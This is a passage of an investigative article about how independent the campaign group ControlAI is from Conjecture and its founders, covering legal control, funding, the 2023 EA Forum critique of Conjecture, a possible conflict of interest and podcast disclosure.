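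This is true of ordinary products. A transcription tool does very little to bring AGI closer, and someone can oppose AGI without opposing software. Conjecture was also far too small to lead the race to AGI.

The justification is weaker for the company's larger ambition. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2023, Leahy discussed cognitive emulation and whether anyone could build an AI as intelligent as a human but no smarter. Such an AI would be AGI by most definitions, and Sanders and Casar's bill would probably ban it. Conjecture was asking people to trust that its design would stay within bounds, much as Anthropic asks them to trust its testing. But Conjecture's leaders, unlike those of a laboratory that races because its rivals do, were asking for laws that could have stopped their own project.

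## How independent ControlAI is

ControlAI is a separate organisation from Conjecture, but much of its thinking comes from Conjecture's founders. Whether this makes it dependent on them depends on whether dependence means control or intellectual influence. Someone can control an organisation by choosing its directors, funding it or making its final decisions, but a person with none of those powers can still supply its ideas. Ownership doesn't always show who has influence either, since a newspaper's owner may ignore what it prints and a charity that nobody owns may do whatever its largest donor wants.

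### Legal control

ControlAI is registered as a company in Britain under the name Secure Future Research Ltd, according to its *Privacy Policy*. It also lobbies in Canada under that name. *Samuel Buteau*, a page of Canadian lobbying records on ControlAI's officer there, lists 114 communications in a year, the latest in July 2026.

A company limited by guarantee has no shareholders, but its members can normally appoint and dismiss its directors. One person can be the only member, so an individual can still control the company. ControlAI's website names its staff but not its members or directors, whose identities are unconfirmed. Their absence from the website is not evidence for or against a link to Conjecture. The company register lists directors and people with significant control, so checking it could answer most of the question of who controls ControlAI.

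The American organisation's board is also unconfirmed. A 501(c)(4) normally files a yearly tax return, Form 990, which names its directors and best-paid staff and reports certain dealings with insiders. ControlAI's first American financial year ended in December 2025, so its first return was due by mid-November 2026, even with an extension. Leahy's pay as US director would first appear in the return for 2026, due in 2027.

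Lobbying records are less helpful because they don't show who controls a client. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* lists three House bills on deepfakes and two lobbyists, both former congressional staff. The client was ControlAI, not Conjecture. The bills are from the 2023–2024 Congress, so this work probably came before ControlAI had an American organisation.

### Money

In April 2026, ControlAI published a plan for spending $50 million a year. It put its chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with that budget and 30% with $500 million, but admits these figures are mostly gut feeling. It asked for gifts of $100,000 or more and said it had no means of taking smaller ones. The plan doesn't name any existing funders. A group that relies on a few very large gifts would lose more of its income by offending one donor than a group with thousands of small subscribers would.

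Official filings may never show who funds ControlAI, so the public will probably find out only if the group discloses it. ControlAI is not a registered charity in Britain, small companies can file very brief accounts, and American non-profits of its type need not publish their donors' names.

Other organisations in the field are more open about funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the amounts for most of a $34.33 million round funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn. ControlAI isn't among the listed recipients, but the list is incomplete and covers only one funder in one year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is listed as receiving $1.6 million. Two of the people evaluating applications, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also help run MIRI, which looks awkward. But the fund broke the sum down by panel, showing that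 their panel recommended only $46,000 and a different one recommended the rest. A similar list from ControlAI would settle many questions about it.

It is unknown whether Conjecture ever gave ControlAI money, office space or staff time. Conjecture handled money for MATS and ARENA, two programmes that train AI safety researchers, as their fiscal sponsor in London. That makes the question reasonable, but it doesn't show that ControlAI had a similar arrangement. Conjecture could not have funded ControlAI's current plans, since it had only a small fraction of $50 million left by the end of 2024.

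### Who sets ControlAI's positions

Miotti runs ControlAI, but Gabriel Alfour clearly influences its strategy. Alfour co-wrote the $50 million plan with Miotti and Alex Amadori, and the plan draws on his essay "The Spectre haunting the 'AI Safety' Community". Alfour complains that people who fear extinction think the public can't understand the risk, so they devise elaborate ways of persuading people instead of telling them about it.

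This idea affects how ControlAI measures its employees' work. One of its main targets is the number of public statements by lawmakers it has briefed, and a statement counts only if it mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. ControlAI considers it a failure if staff spend time promoting concerns about job losses or autonomous weapons. Alfour's essay affects daily work so much that he is clearly influential, even as an outsider. But Miotti may simply agree with him, and the plan doesn't give Alfour a post at ControlAI or any power to overrule its chief executive.

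Leahy now also has influence through his job as ControlAI's US director. With $50 million, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress and six to work with state legislators, and would spend 60% of its advertising money in the US. Leahy would presumably direct much of this. He probably reports to Miotti, but he used to be Miotti's boss and may have more influence than his title suggests. It is not public how ControlAI approves a new position or whether anyone besides Miotti can block one.

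### Agreement with Conjecture

Conjecture argued for ControlAI's central demand before ControlAI existed. In June 2023, Conjecture's leadership wrote in a reply to critics that anyone who wanted to curb the AI race should "push for a ban on developing superintelligence" and strongly oppose the companies trying to build it. ControlAI began four months later with narrower campaigns, and has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024.

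This agreement is not proof of control, because a person can arrive at the same policy without having worked for Leahy. MIRI also wants an international halt, and it was warning about superintelligence two decades before Conjecture opened. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large training runs in March 2023, before Conjecture's reply. The groups do know each other, though. MIRI's Bourgon gave evidence at Canadian parliamentary hearings that ControlAI says it prompted, as did Miotti and Leahy.

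Disagreement would be better evidence of independence, because it would show that ControlAI can take a position its allies dislike. It is unclear whether ControlAI has ever publicly contradicted Leahy or Alfour. The clearest difference is that, in their 2023 essay, the two men wanted to stop all progress towards AGI, whereas ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence. But Alfour has since put his name to ControlAI's plan and Leahy campaigns for it, so they seem to have changed their emphasis together.

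### The 2023 critique of Conjecture

In June 2023, two anonymous authors posted a long attack on Conjecture to the EA Forum, as part of a series called *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. The post does not cover ControlAI, which did not yet exist. One author was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They thought signing it would not be "a wise move professionally speaking", and warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

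They considered Conjecture's research poor and wrote that all of it together would at best meet the standard of a workshop paper, a modest form of academic publication. They thought the company had grown too fast, reaching at least 22 people before it had promising results. It also had no clear plan for what to do when profit and safety conflicted. The founders held most of the votes and investors owned about a third of the company, so no independent board could step in.

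Much of the post concerned Leahy's character, and the evidence for this varies a lot. The best-documented case dates from 2019, when Leahy said he had replicated GPT-2. His results were inaccurate, and his model was weaker than even the smallest version of OpenAI's. He later explained that his scoring code was faulty and that he had mixed test data into the training data. Leahy was an undergraduate at the time and admitted the error publicly, so the episode is weak evidence about how he ran a company years later. The post also blamed him for speeding up the AI race through EleutherAI, where the founder of Stability AI recruited much of his first team, but said Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

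The most serious charge has the least evidence that anyone can check. The authors said that Conjecture had misrepresented itself to funders and had exaggerated its standing among safety researchers when dealing with government. They had also heard that its outreach was reducing policymakers' goodwill toward the field. They gave almost no details because their sources had asked for confidentiality. The authors were unnamed too, so readers had to take the claims on trust, and Conjecture could hardly rebut them without more detail.

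Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It accepted that its research output had been weak, which it had already said publicly, but objected that the authors had judged an outdated strategy. It also accused them of using confidential August 2022 talks with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, and about 15 people who helped distribute its money. The authors replied that over 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture suspected the hostility came from its criticism of effective altruists who had supported OpenAI and Anthropic. The authors said they shared some of that criticism.

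The first version of the post advised people against working at Conjecture, and a later, softer version recommended most other AI safety organisations above it. One reader with no stake in the company thought outsiders needed far better evidence for advice like that. After a discussion, the reader accepted that the advice was appropriate and objected mainly to the wording.

The charges about Leahy's dealings with officials could matter to ControlAI, because persuading lawmakers is now part of his job. Those about the quality of Conjecture's research have little bearing on a campaign group. ControlAI reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, which fits poorly with the claim that his kind of outreach puts policymakers off. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic, and the figure can't show whether Conjecture described itself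 accurately in 2023.

The criticism about growth is also relevant. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025 and wants to expand enormously. Unlike Conjecture in 2022, it can point to measurable results, but its own plan lists the difficulty of keeping a good internal culture while growing "extremely aggressively" among the main obstacles. The authors' proposed remedy, a board of outsiders with real power, would suit a campaign group at least as well as a research company.

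### The conflict-of-interest argument

The 2023 critics feared that business would distort Conjecture's safety work. Business could also have distorted ControlAI's campaigning. No particular critic is the source of this argument, which goes as follows:

1. Conjecture sold AI products, or planned to, and presented its approach as safer than that of its rivals.
2. Rules against very powerful models would hurt those rivals more than Conjecture.
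3. Conjecture's leaders helped to found ControlAI and advised it.
4. ControlAI campaigns for such rules.
5. Their advice may therefore have served Conjecture's business as well as the public.

Conjecture sold a transcription tool, and the critics estimate that about a third of its staff worked on products in 2023. Leahy and Alfour's involvement in ControlAI is also well supported. Miotti could have had a financial interest in Conjecture himself, because start-ups often give employees share options, but it isn't known whether he ever held any.

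The second premise is the weak one. ControlAI's ban would leave existing products on the market, including every rival transcription service. A strict cap on computing power, which Leahy and Miotti both supported, might have helped Conjecture more by stopping large companies from building models that outclassed anything a small one could build. But the 2023 critics pointed out that Conjecture might have to build its products on its competitors' models to keep up, in which case a cap would have held it back too. A broad enough ban could also have stopped Conjecture's plan to build AI with human-level reasoning.

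One of the critics' stories also counts against a commercial motive. A safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. If that is accurate, investors had reason to complain, but it suggests that Leahy used the business to fund safety work. Someone who mainly wanted to make money from AI in 2023 also had much easier options than campaigning to restrict it.

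So the conflict of interest was real but probably small. Such a conflict comes from a person's position and exists even when their advice is honest, which is why the usual remedy is to disclose it. Conjecture's closure since March 2026 has removed most of the remaining conflict, because a company that has stopped trading gains nothing from restrictions on its competitors. But Leahy's personal tie to ControlAI has grown stronger, because he used to advise it from outside and now directs its work in the country where it wants to spend the most.

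### What a podcast audience should know

The description of *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy*, an episode of The ControlAI Podcast apparently from May 2025, lists Miotti as ControlAI's director, Leahy as Conjecture's chief executive and Max Winga as the host. Miotti's and Leahy's titles were correct, but the disclosure fell short because a listener would reasonably expect to hear the heads of two unconnected organisations, one of them an AI company, who had separately concluded that AI could wipe out humanity.

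Miotti had worked for Leahy, the two had written *The Compendium* together a few months earlier, and Winga had probably worked at Conjecture too. The description doesn't mention that Leahy advised ControlAI, but he may not have been an adviser yet, and the speakers may have explained their connections in the recording. Many people read only the description, however, so it should have included one more sentence: "Leahy runs Conjecture, where Miotti used to work, and they co-wrote *The Compendium*." If Leahy was already advising ControlAI, the sentence should have included that too.
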